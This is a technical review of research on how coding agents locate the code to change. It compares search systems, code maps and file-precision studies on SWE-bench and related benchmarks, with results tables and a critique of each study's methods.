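In *A²Agent*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) train a small model to search a repository. They noticed that other small search agents often found the right code but failed to report it, which happened in more than 40% of the failures of every system they compared. They therefore reward the model at each step for finding a new location that the developers changed, and at the end for an accurate answer that includes the correct locations it found. They judge each action by comparing it with actions from other attempts at the same issue that had just taken the same steps. The trained model's searches return about 40% less text than those of the other systems.

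A²Agent, LocAgent and CoSIL each used the same four-billion-parameter model to search for the code to change, then passed the locations they found to the same repair program. The program resolved 38.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with A²Agent's locations, 31.8% with LocAgent's and 27.6% with CoSIL's.

### Design against model

Warrier and colleagues compared CuraLoc with three other systems on 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One, RepoSearcher, is an agent that alternates between reasoning and retrieving code. A first answer counts as correct only if it covers everything the fix changed, which is possible in just 335 of the tasks.

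| System | First answer correct, GPT-5.2 | First answer correct, GPT-6 Astra | All changed files in top ten, GPT-6 Astra | Tokens per task, GPT-5.2 | Tokens per task, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraLoc | 59.3% | 67.0% | 94.5% | 126,000 | 139,000 |
| RepoSearcher | 56.2% | 66.7% | 94.1% | 72,000 | 105,000 |
| LocAgent | 53.8% | 63.2% | 96.9% | 1,293,000 | 95,000 |
| Agentless | 39.6% | 59.7% | 90.3% | not available | 28,000 |

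With GPT-5.2, CuraLoc, which plans its search in advance, was more accurate than LocAgent, which searches step by step, and used a tenth of the tokens. With GPT-6 Astra, LocAgent used fewer tokens than CuraLoc, and Agentless, an older system with fixed stages, did as well as CuraLoc had with GPT-5.2. The Astra results come from one run per system, but the changes are large. A better model seems to make up for much of the weakness in a search design, but it doesn't always reduce token use. With the change to Astra, LocAgent's token use fell by more than 90%, while CuraLoc's and RepoSearcher's rose.

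Which system ranks best depends on how its list of files is used. LocAgent's first answer is wrong more often than CuraLoc's, but its lists include every file in the fix more often than any other system's. If an agent could edit only the listed files, LocAgent's lists would have ruled out the developers' fix in about 3% of tasks, and CuraLoc's in 5.5%. These figures are optimistic for real work because the 454 tasks exclude fixes that change no existing function or class, and their repositories were probably in the models' training data.

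The code an agent has read may be a safer limit than the code it reports as needing changes. With GPT-5.2, LocAgent failed to list all the changed functions and classes in 284 runs, but in 182 of those its search results had included all of them. Counting those runs as successes would raise its share of complete results from 79% to about 92%. However, the set would be much larger, because an agent reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant.

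Plain shell search works well when the model is strong. In Kim, Bae and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a shell and no editing tools found 83% of the changed files in SWE-bench Verified on average, with a precision of 85%. The larger of A²Agent's models, which had graph and text search tools, found 80% with a precision of 70%. Sonnet is surely much larger than that model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools, but it fits the finding in *ContextBench* that elaborate scaffolds retrieve code no better than simple ones. Sonnet's score dropped below 1% when it had editing tools, presumably because it tried to fix the bug instead of listing locations.

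### Five code maps against plain tools

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, tested how much graph tools add to a product that already searches well. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, at its low effort setting. In one condition, it had only its own tools for reading, searching, editing and running commands. In the other five, it could also query one map of the repository:

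- The containment map links files to the classes and functions inside them.
- The call map and the import map are graphs of the kinds described earlier.
- The documentation map has no links and ranks code by its comments and signatures.
- The combined map merges containment, calls and imports.

Queries to the maps work in a similar way. A server finds the best text matches with BM25, expands from them along the map's links, ranks the results with a random walk with restart, and returns source code grouped by file. The documentation server skips the expansion and the random walk.

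The agent's task differs across the four benchmarks. In the 152 tasks from LinuxFLBench, the agent reads a bug report about the Linux kernel and lists up to ten files that may contain the fault. In the 253 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it must write a working fix, and in the 166 from SecBench, it must patch a security hole. In the 161 from SWT-bench, it must write a test that reproduces a reported bug.

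| Map | LinuxFLBench: faulty file in top ten | SWE-bench Pro: resolved | SecBench: patched | SWT-bench: reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 49.0% | 28.9% | 44.7% |
| Containment | 75.7% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 45.3% |
| Calls | 77.0% | 46.2% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Imports | 75.7% | 49.4% | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Documentation | 77.0% | 44.3% | 31.3% | 47.2% |
| Combined | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 47.8% |

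On LinuxFLBench, the maps improved the agent's list of candidate files but did not consistently improve its first choice. The agent ranked the faulty file first in 57.2% of tasks without a map, and in 52.6% to 58.6% with one. The combined map gave the clearest result. With it, the agent found the faulty file in 17 tasks where it had failed with plain tools, and it still found every faulty file it had found with plain tools.

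On the other benchmarks, the agent ran each task only once per condition, and many of the differences could be due to chance. On SecBench, for example, the agent did better with the call map on 18 tasks and worse on 9. If the map made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

The effects on cost were larger, though they went in both directions:

| Benchmark | Tokens, no map | Tokens, with a map | File reads, no map | File reads, with a map | Seconds, no map | Seconds, with a map |
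|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinuxFLBench | 1.01 million | 0.61–0.75 million | 8.4 | 0.3–1.1 | 67 | 82–106 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3.12 million | 2.31–2.59 million | 12.7 | 7.6–8.7 | 269 | 194–209 |
| SecBench | 0.68 million | 0.61–0.70 million | 7.2 | 3.6–4.7 | 66 | 136–290 |
| SWT-bench | 1.67 million | 1.69–1.87 million | 12.7 | 9.7–12.1 | 161 | 170–201 |

On LinuxFLBench, every map cut token use by at least a quarter, and the combined map by 39%. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent opened about a third fewer files and resolved roughly as many tasks. This suggests that much of what an agent usually reads on such tasks isn't essential, at least when the agent has another way to access the code.

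The drop in file reads overstates the reduction in code the agent saw, because map queries also return source code. On LinuxFLBench, 8 to 13 map queries replaced most of the agent's reads and searches, and the agent treated the returned code as already read. A tool that counts opened files would miss this code, and a limit on the read command would not restrict it unless the limit also covered the map server.

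Agents with a map were also told to use it, and on repair tasks a script forced them to query the map once before they could read files in their usual way. Some of the drop in reading may come from that instruction rather than the map itself. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the two effects.

### Two bugs in the Linux kernel

One LinuxFLBench report describes a kernel that freezes while a user copies files with rsync to an NFS folder on another machine. NFS is a system for sharing files over a network, and its kernel code is in fs/nfs. But the fault is two layers further down, in net/sunrpc/clnt.c, which is part of the kernel code that NFS relies on to send requests to other machines.

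The wording of the bug report points to fs/nfs, and the agent with plain tools had not found the faulty file, clnt.c, after 42 actions. The containment and import maps also led only to code around fs/nfs. Containment links never leave a file. The import map probably missed clnt.c because a C file usually includes the header that declares a function, not the file that implements it. The call map traced the chain of calls from the NFS code to clnt.c and ranked that file ninth, so a list of ten files included the fault, but a limit of five would have excluded it.

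In the other report, a WiFi card hangs when the computer goes to sleep. The fault is in the card's own driver, drivers/net/wireless/atmel.c, and this time plain keyword search ranked that file first.

Using the call map, the agent followed calls related to loading firmware and waking the machine, and ended up in general power-management code and the code for PCMCIA, an old standard for plug-in cards. It never reached the faulty driver, because the driver loads its firmware without a direct call. For C code, the map links a call to a function only when their names match, so it misses the callbacks that kernel drivers often rely on. An agent limited to the files listed by the call map could not have reached the fault, although a simple search for the right word would have found it.

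### Which bugs each map suits

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues read the trajectories wherever a map changed the outcome. On LinuxFLBench, they found these patterns:

| Map | Bugs it helped to locate | Bugs it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The report names or implies the faulty function | The symptom and the fault are in different files |
| Calls | The fault is in a caller or callee of the reported function | Calls lead to the wrong neighbours, or popular helper functions crowd out the faulty file |
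| Imports | The report names a function or interface | The faulty file is specific to one processor type or protocol, and imports don't lead to it |
| Documentation | The file's comments or names use the report's words | The report describes only a crash |
| Combined | A named function, or a fault in a different subsystem from the symptom | None that plain tools found |

The researchers assigned these labels after seeing the results, and a call map's successes would naturally involve calls. The failures are more informative, because each map missed faults outside the one kind of link it records. An agent can't know in advance which kind of bug it has, which strengthens the case for combining text and structure in a candidate set.

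On SecBench, the prompts often include the stack trace of a crash, which gives the agent a good place to start in the call map. In one case, the video tool GPAC wrote past the end of its memory while reading an AVI file. The agent with plain tools added a size check in the library where the crash occurred, but the program still failed. With the call map, the agent went from the crashing function to the code that called it and fixed the bug there with one line.

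But a call map can also keep the agent too close to the crash. In the audio decoder FAAD2, the agent with the call map edited the crashing file, and its patch failed. With plain tools, the agent changed a different file so that the decoder rejected the invalid data earlier, and that patch worked. Limiting edits to code close to the crash would have excluded this fix.

On SWE-bench Pro, better maps could have prevented few of the losses. Across the five maps, agents failed 124 times on tasks that the agent with plain tools had resolved, and in 100 of those failures they had found the right files but written a wrong patch. Some fixes also required changes that no map could have pointed to: replacing a name throughout the repository, creating a new file, or editing a configuration file that the maps did not cover.

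For the easiest bug reports, a documentation map can increase token use without helping the agent find the fault. One kernel report named the faulty file, and the agent with plain tools located it in a few actions. With the map, the agent found the same file but kept querying, and used nearly 28 times as many tokens.

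## How much agents read beyond the fix

The experiment with code maps suggests that agents could skip some of the files they usually read. How much they could skip is harder to determine, because an agent may need to read a file that the fix doesn't change. Two studies measured file precision, the share of the files an agent read that the task required. One reported about 0.1 and the other 0.34 to 0.71, mostly because the researchers counted differently.

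### Reading judged against the developers' patch

Kim and colleagues count a file as relevant only if the reference patch changes it. They ran GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models in three scaffolds. SWE-agent gives the model special commands for viewing and editing files, OpenHands has tools for reading, writing and running commands, and LiveSWEAgent offers only a shell. The runs produced 16,758 trajectories, 9,500 on SWE-bench Verified and 7,258 on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

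For each run, a script collected the files that the agent viewed, including files it named in shell commands such as cat or grep, and the functions that appeared in the output. These are the averages for SWE-bench Verified:

| Measure | SWE-agent | OpenHands | LiveSWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files viewed | 8.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| File recall | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| File precision | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
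| Function recall | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Function precision | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The imaginary agent in the shop program opened eight files to change one, so its precision was 0.125, which is about average for SWE-agent.

These averages seem to cover all the models, including two that resolved fewer than 15% of the tasks. GPT-5 with SWE-agent opened at least one changed file in 490 of the 500 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.78. A stronger model would probably find more of the right files than the table suggests.

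Function precision is low partly because the files that a fix changes contain 102 functions on average, so displaying a long stretch of one brings in many functions unrelated to the bug.

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files than necessary. They get this figure by inverting precision (1/0.12 is about 8, and 1/0.08 is about 12). But the fixes change 1.4 files on average, and dividing the number of files viewed by 1.4 gives a ratio of only 5.6 to 6.8.

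Part of the difference arises because agents miss some of the changed files. SWE-agent's recall of 0.78 means it finds about 1.1 of the 1.4 files, and 8.2 divided by 1.1 is 7.5. The rest probably comes from averaging. The researchers calculate precision for each run before taking the mean, so every task counts equally. Most fixes change one file, and an agent that opens eight files for such a fix can't have a precision above 1/8. A few large fixes raise the average to 1.4 files but have little effect on average precision.

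Sixfold is therefore the better estimate of how many more files an agent opens than a fix changes. Neither ratio measures how much of the reading was unnecessary.

The researchers' wider reference adds code one call away from the fix and averages about 12 files. Mean file recall over all trajectories is 0.292 against this reference, down from 0.756 against the narrower one. Multiplying 0.292 by 12 gives a rough estimate of 3.5, so perhaps three or four of the eight or nine files an agent opens are changed files or their immediate neighbours in the call graph. The true number is probably lower, because agents are likely to cover a smaller share of large neighbourhoods.

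### Reading judged against the needed context

*ContextBench* uses the code that human annotators considered sufficient for a fix, which averages four files per task. Its main results cover 500 of its 1,136 tasks. With GPT-5, the five scaffolds scored as follows:

| Scaffold | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
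| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49.0% |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45.2% |
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51.2% |

Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had the lowest file precision and the highest resolve rate. The differences in resolve rate are small, but they don't suggest that reading too many files did much harm.

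These scores cover only the files and lines the agents listed, not everything they opened. When an agent tries to submit its patch, the program holds back the submission and prompts the agent for a list of files and line ranges, excluding tests. The researchers then compare this list with the annotated context. A file precision of 0.71 therefore means that 71% of the files mini-SWE-agent listed were needed, and it may have opened many others that it didn't list.

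The instructions also differ between scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent is told to list the code it used to generate the patch, while SWE-agent is told to list all the source files and line ranges it examined. An honest answer to the second instruction will be longer. This could explain some of the gap between 0.71 and 0.54, and it weakens the benchmark's conclusion that elaborate scaffolds retrieve code no better than a plain shell. The difference in instructions can't explain everything, because OpenHands is also told to list the code it used, and it scored only 0.40.

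The researchers also ran four models in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | File recall | File precision | Share of each later view already seen | Needed code seen but not listed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 49% | 18% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 71% | 20% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 56% | 43% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 67% | 44% | 40.2% |

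The fifth column covers the needed code that an agent saw at least once and gives the share missing from its final list. *ContextBench* describes this missing code more broadly, as context that the agents retrieved but did not use. The calculation excludes irrelevant files, so GPT-5's figure of 18% doesn't mean that it used the other 82% of what it read. An agent could also have relied on a passage and forgotten to list it.

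### Why the two studies disagree

SWE-agent has a file precision of 0.12 in Kim and colleagues' data and 0.54 in *ContextBench*, and OpenHands has 0.08 and 0.40. A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose SWE-agent opens 8.2 files, as in Kim and colleagues' data, on a task that needs four, and finds 73% of those four, as in *ContextBench*. It has then opened 2.9 needed files, for a precision of 0.35. So raising the number of relevant files from 1.4 to four closes most of the gap. The rest would be explained if the agent listed only five or six of the files it had opened. For OpenHands, the same calculation gives 0.31, and the agent would have to list about seven of its 9.5 files to reach 0.40.

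The calculation cannot separate the effects of the measure and the choice of tasks, because *ContextBench* favours fixes that spread over many files. The calculation also assumes that agents open no more files on hard tasks than on easy ones. If they open more, leaving files off the list accounts for more of the gap.

For more ordinary fixes, the core in Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Explore is a better guide to what an agent needs. Agents found about 65% of the core's 4.3 files, or 2.8 per task, so an agent that opens eight files has probably opened about three that it needed. Judged by the reference patch, seven of the eight look like excess, but about two of those seven are in the core, which leaves roughly five.

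Reading those five files may still be useful. An agent can reasonably open the shop's tax file to check whether a wrong total comes from there. If the tax calculation is correct, the reference patch will not include that file, and annotators tracing what the fix depends on would have no reason to include it either.

### What the remaining reading is for

None of these studies groups files by why the agent opened them, so one can only estimate how much reading serves each purpose.

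Agents do some of this extra reading to orient themselves before editing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks (correlation 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78). This suggests that early reading is useful, but the comparison covers only 19 agents, and stronger models may edit later and resolve more tasks without one causing the other. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about step nine on average, while one built on the much older Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately.

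Agents don't seem to adjust this reading to the task. In six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined more closely, the time before the first edit was about the same for small and large fixes. An agent that always explores for nine steps probably reads more than it needs when the fix is obvious. A short list of likely files could save the most reading on these tasks.

Agents also read to learn how a project usually does things. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a Django task in which fields with a fixed set of choices returned values of an unexpected type. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug, then tried complicated changes to how Django creates or stores the choices. Prometheus, which had gathered more context about the repository, followed an existing Django pattern and changed how a choice converts to text. The files that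 show such a pattern may be far from the fix in any graph of the code. This is a single case, and the three agents used different models, so the extra reading may not explain Prometheus's success.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of recorded events in 557 sessions with real users involved documentation, and that these events were spread over the whole session. More than a third of them concerned instruction files written for agents, such as AGENTS.md, another quarter concerned notes that agents wrote for themselves, and only 1.3% concerned API references. Agents consulted configuration files 195 times but edited or created them only 10 times, so a system could give agents read-only access to such files.

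Agents often reread code. In *ContextBench*, an average of 49% to 71% of the code in each later view had already appeared earlier in the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread the most and also resolved the most tasks. Rereading uses tokens but adds no files to the read footprint, so limiting which files an agent may open would not reduce rereading.

How often agents reread files can change a lot even when the number of files they read barely changes. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents' work on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Over 33 tasks, the number of return visits to files differed by about a third between the versions, but the number of files read differed by 3%.

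Scaffold rules require some of the reading. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an editing tool that rejects any change to a file until the agent has read the whole file, so a one-line fix in a 2,000-line file requires reading all 2,000 lines. The tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) requires the agent to reread any file that has changed since the agent last read it. Both rules prevent careless edits, but they also increase the number of lines read, which a researcher might wrongly attribute to the model.

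An agent can also wander, which means it keeps reading without getting closer to a fix. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, where Prometheus correctly found that Pylint applied its ignore rules too late. Prometheus then kept reading to learn how the configuration options worked, and reached a limit before writing a patch.

A long run doesn't necessarily mean that an agent wandered, because harder tasks take longer and fail more often. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for each of their 19 agents. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average, 44.0 against 39.6. A limit on the number of steps could therefore stop useful work as well as wandering.

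### Where failed runs go wrong

If agents failed mainly because they never found the right files, better localization would fix many of their failures. Kim and colleagues tested this by sorting failed runs according to the earliest stage at which the agent covered less than half of what the reference patch changed. It may have viewed too few of the changed files, seen too few of the changed functions, or edited too few of them. If it passed all three stages, it had edited at least half of the right functions and still produced a patch that failed the tests. GPT-5's failures divide as follows:

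| Benchmark and scaffold | Failed runs | Too few files viewed | Too few functions seen | Too few functions edited | Right place, wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 163 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 158 | 11.4% | 3.2% | 17.7% | 67.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 176 | 5.1% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 67.6% |
| PolyBench Verified, SWE-agent | 208 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
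| PolyBench Verified, OpenHands | 202 | 19.8% | 36.6% | 9.9% | 33.7% |
| PolyBench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 239 | 16.7% | 54.8% | 4.6% | 23.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 rarely failed because it couldn't find the right files. With SWE-agent, it viewed less than half of the files changed by the fix in only 11 of the 163 failures (6.7%). For a fix that changes one file, this means it never opened that file. The threshold is lenient for larger fixes, because an agent that opens one of two changed files passes. With a 70% threshold, the share of failures in which GPT-5 viewed too few files rose to 18.4%.

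Results on PolyBench are less favourable. With SWE-agent, GPT-5 viewed too few of the changed files in 18.8% of its failures. In another 41.3%, it viewed enough files but too few of the functions that needed changing. The script may have missed some functions that GPT-5 did view, because it falls back on simple text patterns when it cannot parse the code. Even so, a limit that works well on famous Python projects may exclude the fix more often elsewhere. Weaker models do much worse. For example, Qwen3-8B viewed too few of the changed files in 99.2% of its PolyBench failures with SWE-agent.

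Majgaonkar and colleagues looked at where patches made changes, not at what the agents read. They checked whether each patch changed every file in the reference patch:

| Outcome | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 94–97% | 92–96% |
| Failed | 73–81% | 59–67% |

The ranges cover OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus. According to the paper's abstract, most runs identify the problematic files, "72-81% even in failures", but this applies only to SWE-bench Lite, where every fix changes one file. On SWE-bench Verified, at least a third of the failed patches left out one or more files that the developers had changed. That is far more than the 6.7% in GPT-5's failures with SWE-agent, partly because this measure requires the agent to change all the files, while the 6.7% figure required it only to view half of them. The agents also used different and mostly older models.

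The two studies' results differ widely for functions. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 21% to 34% of successful patches changed all the functions that the developers had changed, while Kim and colleagues found that more than 90% of successful runs changed at least 80% of them. Differences between models are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the studies' scripts probably identify functions differently. The file counts are more reliable because a patch includes the path of every file it changes.

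An agent that finds the right file may still try to fix the bug at the wrong level. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each correct fix changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent on each task found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on a high-resolution screen. The developers added three lines to figure.py so that the program would save the original value. The agent found figure.py and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files that handle different displays. A limit on edits would have ruled out that attempt, but the agent still might not have found the correct fix.

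Other agents find the right code but still fail to fix it. Kim and colleagues examined 914 failed SWE-agent runs that had edited the right functions. In 39.7% of them, the agent abandoned, overwrote or broke its own progress. In five cases, it had already written a patch identical to the developers' fix, then spoiled it with later edits. On a Django task about two-digit years in dates, GPT-5 tried several times to edit the right file, but some of the edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there. Its final patch changed an unrelated file that handles database migrations.

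Confirming that a file is relevant can help an agent that has already opened it. Kim and colleagues reran GPT-5 with SWE-agent, and whenever the agent viewed a file that the reference patch changes, they added a message confirming that it was relevant. GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%. The message appeared only after the agent had viewed a relevant file, so it can't have helped the agent find the first one. The agent may have spent less effort on alternatives or avoided moving the fix elsewhere. A real system can't provide this message, because it would need the developers' fix.

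### Real sessions and newer models

Benchmarks consist mostly of well-described bugs, but people use coding agents for much more than fixing bugs. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions with real users, 18.2% of prompts are requests to explain existing code or behaviour, and 12.1% are requests for debugging. A user who asks how invoices work wants the agent to read many files and change none, so comparing the files it read with the files it changed would make no sense.

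The sessions do resemble benchmark runs in their order of work, with agents usually reading and searching before they edit files and run build commands. Shell commands make up more than 45% of tool calls, so counting only dedicated file reads would miss files that the agent printed through the shell. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent also handed at least one task to a subagent, and a count of what the main agent read would leave out the subagent's reading.

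A real session usually has no independent fix to compare against, so researchers can't calculate precision as they do on a benchmark. Field data also come from an unusual group of users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The developers in SWE-chat all opted in, and *AgentLogs* (2026) argues that this biases the sample towards successful sessions. Another collection, TraceLab, is released without the inputs to the agent's tools, which would normally include the names of the files it read. *AgentLogs* instead uses logs that GitHub publishes for agents working on public repositories, so it doesn't depend on volunteers, but nearly all of its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

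All the precision figures come from models that are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the strongest model in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study is Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, may find the right files more often, but Warrier and colleagues' token counts suggest they won't always read less.

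## What tighter localization does to the success rate

An agent that opens eight files to change one could probably manage with fewer. Whether it would still fix as many bugs depends on how one narrows its view. Researchers have tried three interventions that are easy to confuse:

| Intervention | What changes | In the shop program | If the system picks the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | The agent learns where to look but can still read everything | A note names discount as the likely fault | The agent can ignore the note |
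| Removing | The system strips seemingly irrelevant code from what the agent reads | The agent opens pricing and gets only the lines about discounts | The agent can ask for the full file |
| Hiding | The agent can't read anything outside a candidate set | The agent sees only discount and rates | The agent has to work without the missing code |

Only hiding limits what an agent can read, so experiments on pointing or removing can't show how such a limit would affect the success rate. The effects of pointing described so far are modest. Confirming relevant files raised GPT-5's resolve rate by 4.6 points, and code maps left the rate on SWE-bench Pro roughly unchanged.

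### Sixty-one ways to show a model the right code

In their study of localization context, Sepidband and colleagues varied the code a model saw and the locations the prompt identified for editing. GPT-5-mini received the issue and some code for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and wrote one patch per task without tools. The researchers used oracle localization, giving the model the correct locations from the reference patch. The prompt listed the files to change as confirmed edit locations and any other files as secondary context.

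The model received the full text of the files to change in every condition except one, which included no code. Some conditions added those files' import neighbours (the files that they import or that import them), and others added files that a language model had chosen. When the import neighbours were too long for GPT-5-mini's input, a second model ranked them and dropped the least relevant.

The prompt could also point to places within the visible files. The four options for functions, classes and global statements were none, the changed ones, the changed ones plus their callers and callees, and the changed ones plus a model's suggestions. The five options for lines were none, the changed lines, the changed lines plus ten more on either side, a program slice, and a model's suggestions. These pointers added hardly any code, because the model already had the full files. Three sets of files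 with 20 combinations of pointers each, plus the condition without code, make 61 configurations.

| Visible files | Average number of files | Resolved without pointers | Average over all 20 combinations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6% | – | – |
| Files to change | 1.25 | 56.2% | 58.2% | 56.0–60.2% |
| The same plus import neighbours | 18.1 | 59.4% | 59.1% | 55.2–60.8% |
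| The same plus model-chosen files | 8.5 | 60.6% | 60.9% | 58.4–63.4% |

Nearly all of the gain in resolve rate came from showing the model the files to change. Adding their import neighbours multiplied the tokens by eight, but the resolve rate did not fall and may have risen slightly. Showing only the files to change therefore saved tokens but did not raise the resolve rate, even though the model had information on which files to edit.

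Marking the code to change within those files helped only a little. With only the files to change visible, marking the changed functions and classes raised the number of resolved tasks from 281 to 295. Marking the changed lines instead raised it to 282, and marking both raised it to 299, or 59.8%. The model still failed on about 40% of tasks when the exact location of the developers' fix was marked, which agrees with the earlier finding that most of GPT-5's failures on this benchmark were incorrect patches made in the correct location.

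Marking the exact lines made no difference on average across all twelve combinations of files and functions. The paper's text reports a loss of 0.8 tasks, but the changes in its table sum to zero. Marking ten extra lines on either side reduced the number of solved tasks by an average of three out of 500, and marking a slice reduced it by about four.

The results for model-chosen files depend on information no real system could have. The model that chose them saw the correct files, functions and line numbers, along with the issue and the path of every Python file in the repository. It was therefore choosing useful extra files to go with a fix whose location it already knew. Sepidband and colleagues also treat this step as adding little overhead, at an average of 549 input tokens, but a list of several hundred file paths would take far more.

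### How much single attempts can support

A model may resolve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and Sepidband and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The 20 results for each set of files have a standard deviation of six to eight tasks, which gives a rough idea of the noise, though some of that variation must come from real effects of the pointers. If it were all noise, the difference between two single results would have a standard deviation of about ten tasks, or two percentage points.

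By that measure, the 3.2-point gain from adding import neighbours could easily be chance. The 4.4-point gain from model-chosen files is more convincing, but its starting figure of 56.2% is the second lowest of the 20 results for that set of files. The averages suggest a gain of 2.7 points, and model-chosen files did better in 19 of the 20 matched comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, though, because the extra files were chosen once per task and reused, so a lucky choice would have counted 20 times.

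The best result, 317 resolved tasks (63.4%), came from model-chosen files and functions with the exact lines marked. It is the highest of 20 results that average 304.5 resolved tasks with a standard deviation of six. Chance alone would put the highest of 20 such results at about 316, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer that combination. The increase from 18 resolved tasks without code to 281 with the right files is far too large for these doubts to matter.

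### How extra code helps and misleads

One Django task shows why a model may need files that it doesn't change. A function that looks up records by a unique field rejected fields whose uniqueness was declared in a separate constraint. When GPT-5-mini was given only the file to change, it wrote its own check of the constraints and got it wrong. When it was also given the file's import neighbours, it found and used Django's existing list of such constraints, which is outside the changed file.

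Extra code can also draw a model away from the fault. In SymPy, an algebra library, a substitution crashed because the code for remainders didn't handle an error from a function it called. The model fixed the remainder code when it was shown neighbouring files linked by imports. When it was shown files chosen by a model instead, it changed how another file raises the error, and the patch failed. A limit on edits would have blocked that patch.

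Pointers can mislead a model in the same way. Another SymPy function ignored the third coordinate when it measured the distance between a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional point. When the prompt marked only the code to change, the model correctly filled in the missing coordinate with zero. When the prompt also marked related geometry functions, the model made the program reject such pairs of points. Each configuration was tried only once, so any of these cases might have had the opposite result on a second run.

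### How well search methods choose five regions

Zhang and colleagues replaced oracle localization with the output of real search methods and hid everything else. They compared each method's output with their core, essentially the code that agents read in every successful run. They built the core from an average of 2.9 successful runs per task by models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

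A language model could add regions to the core only if agents had visited them repeatedly, or if they lay next to the core or close to the patch. This rule favours code near the patch over distant code that might have been just as useful.

Each search method could return up to five regions, each a file path and a range of lines. All the agents, including Claude Code, used GPT-5.4. One score, context efficiency, is the share of the returned lines that belong to the core or that at least one successful run had read.

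| Source of the visible code | Core files found | Core lines found | Context efficiency | Resolved with all other code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core itself | 92% | 95% | 1.00 | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 0.90 | 59.3% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 0.76 | 50.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64% | 15% | 0.75 | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 0.83 | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 65% | 18% | 0.74 | 47.7% |
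| OrcaLoca | 13% | 3% | 0.32 | 45.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 28% | 23% | 0.74 | 44.7% |
| LocAgent | 54% | 19% | 0.80 | 44.7% |
| AweAgent | 68% | 14% | 0.83 | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF, an older word-matching score | 14% | 5% | 0.19 | 26.0% |
| Embeddings | 9% | 3% | 0.10 | 23.3% |
| BM25 | 8% | 2% | 0.09 | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 4.7% |

The core scores below 100% because the five-region limit applied to it too. The five general-purpose agents (Codex, mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, OpenHands and AweAgent) reached most of the core files but found less than a fifth of the core lines. mini-SWE-agent reached 34% of the files with GLM-4.7 and 66% with GPT-5.4, but it found no more than 19% of the lines with any model.

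### Repairing bugs with everything else hidden

For the repair runs, Zhang and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent each method's regions for 150 tasks. They blanked the other lines in the selected files, which kept the line numbers the same, and hid all other files. They then ran the benchmark's tests on the original repository with the agent's patch applied, so hiding code from the agent didn't break the program being tested.

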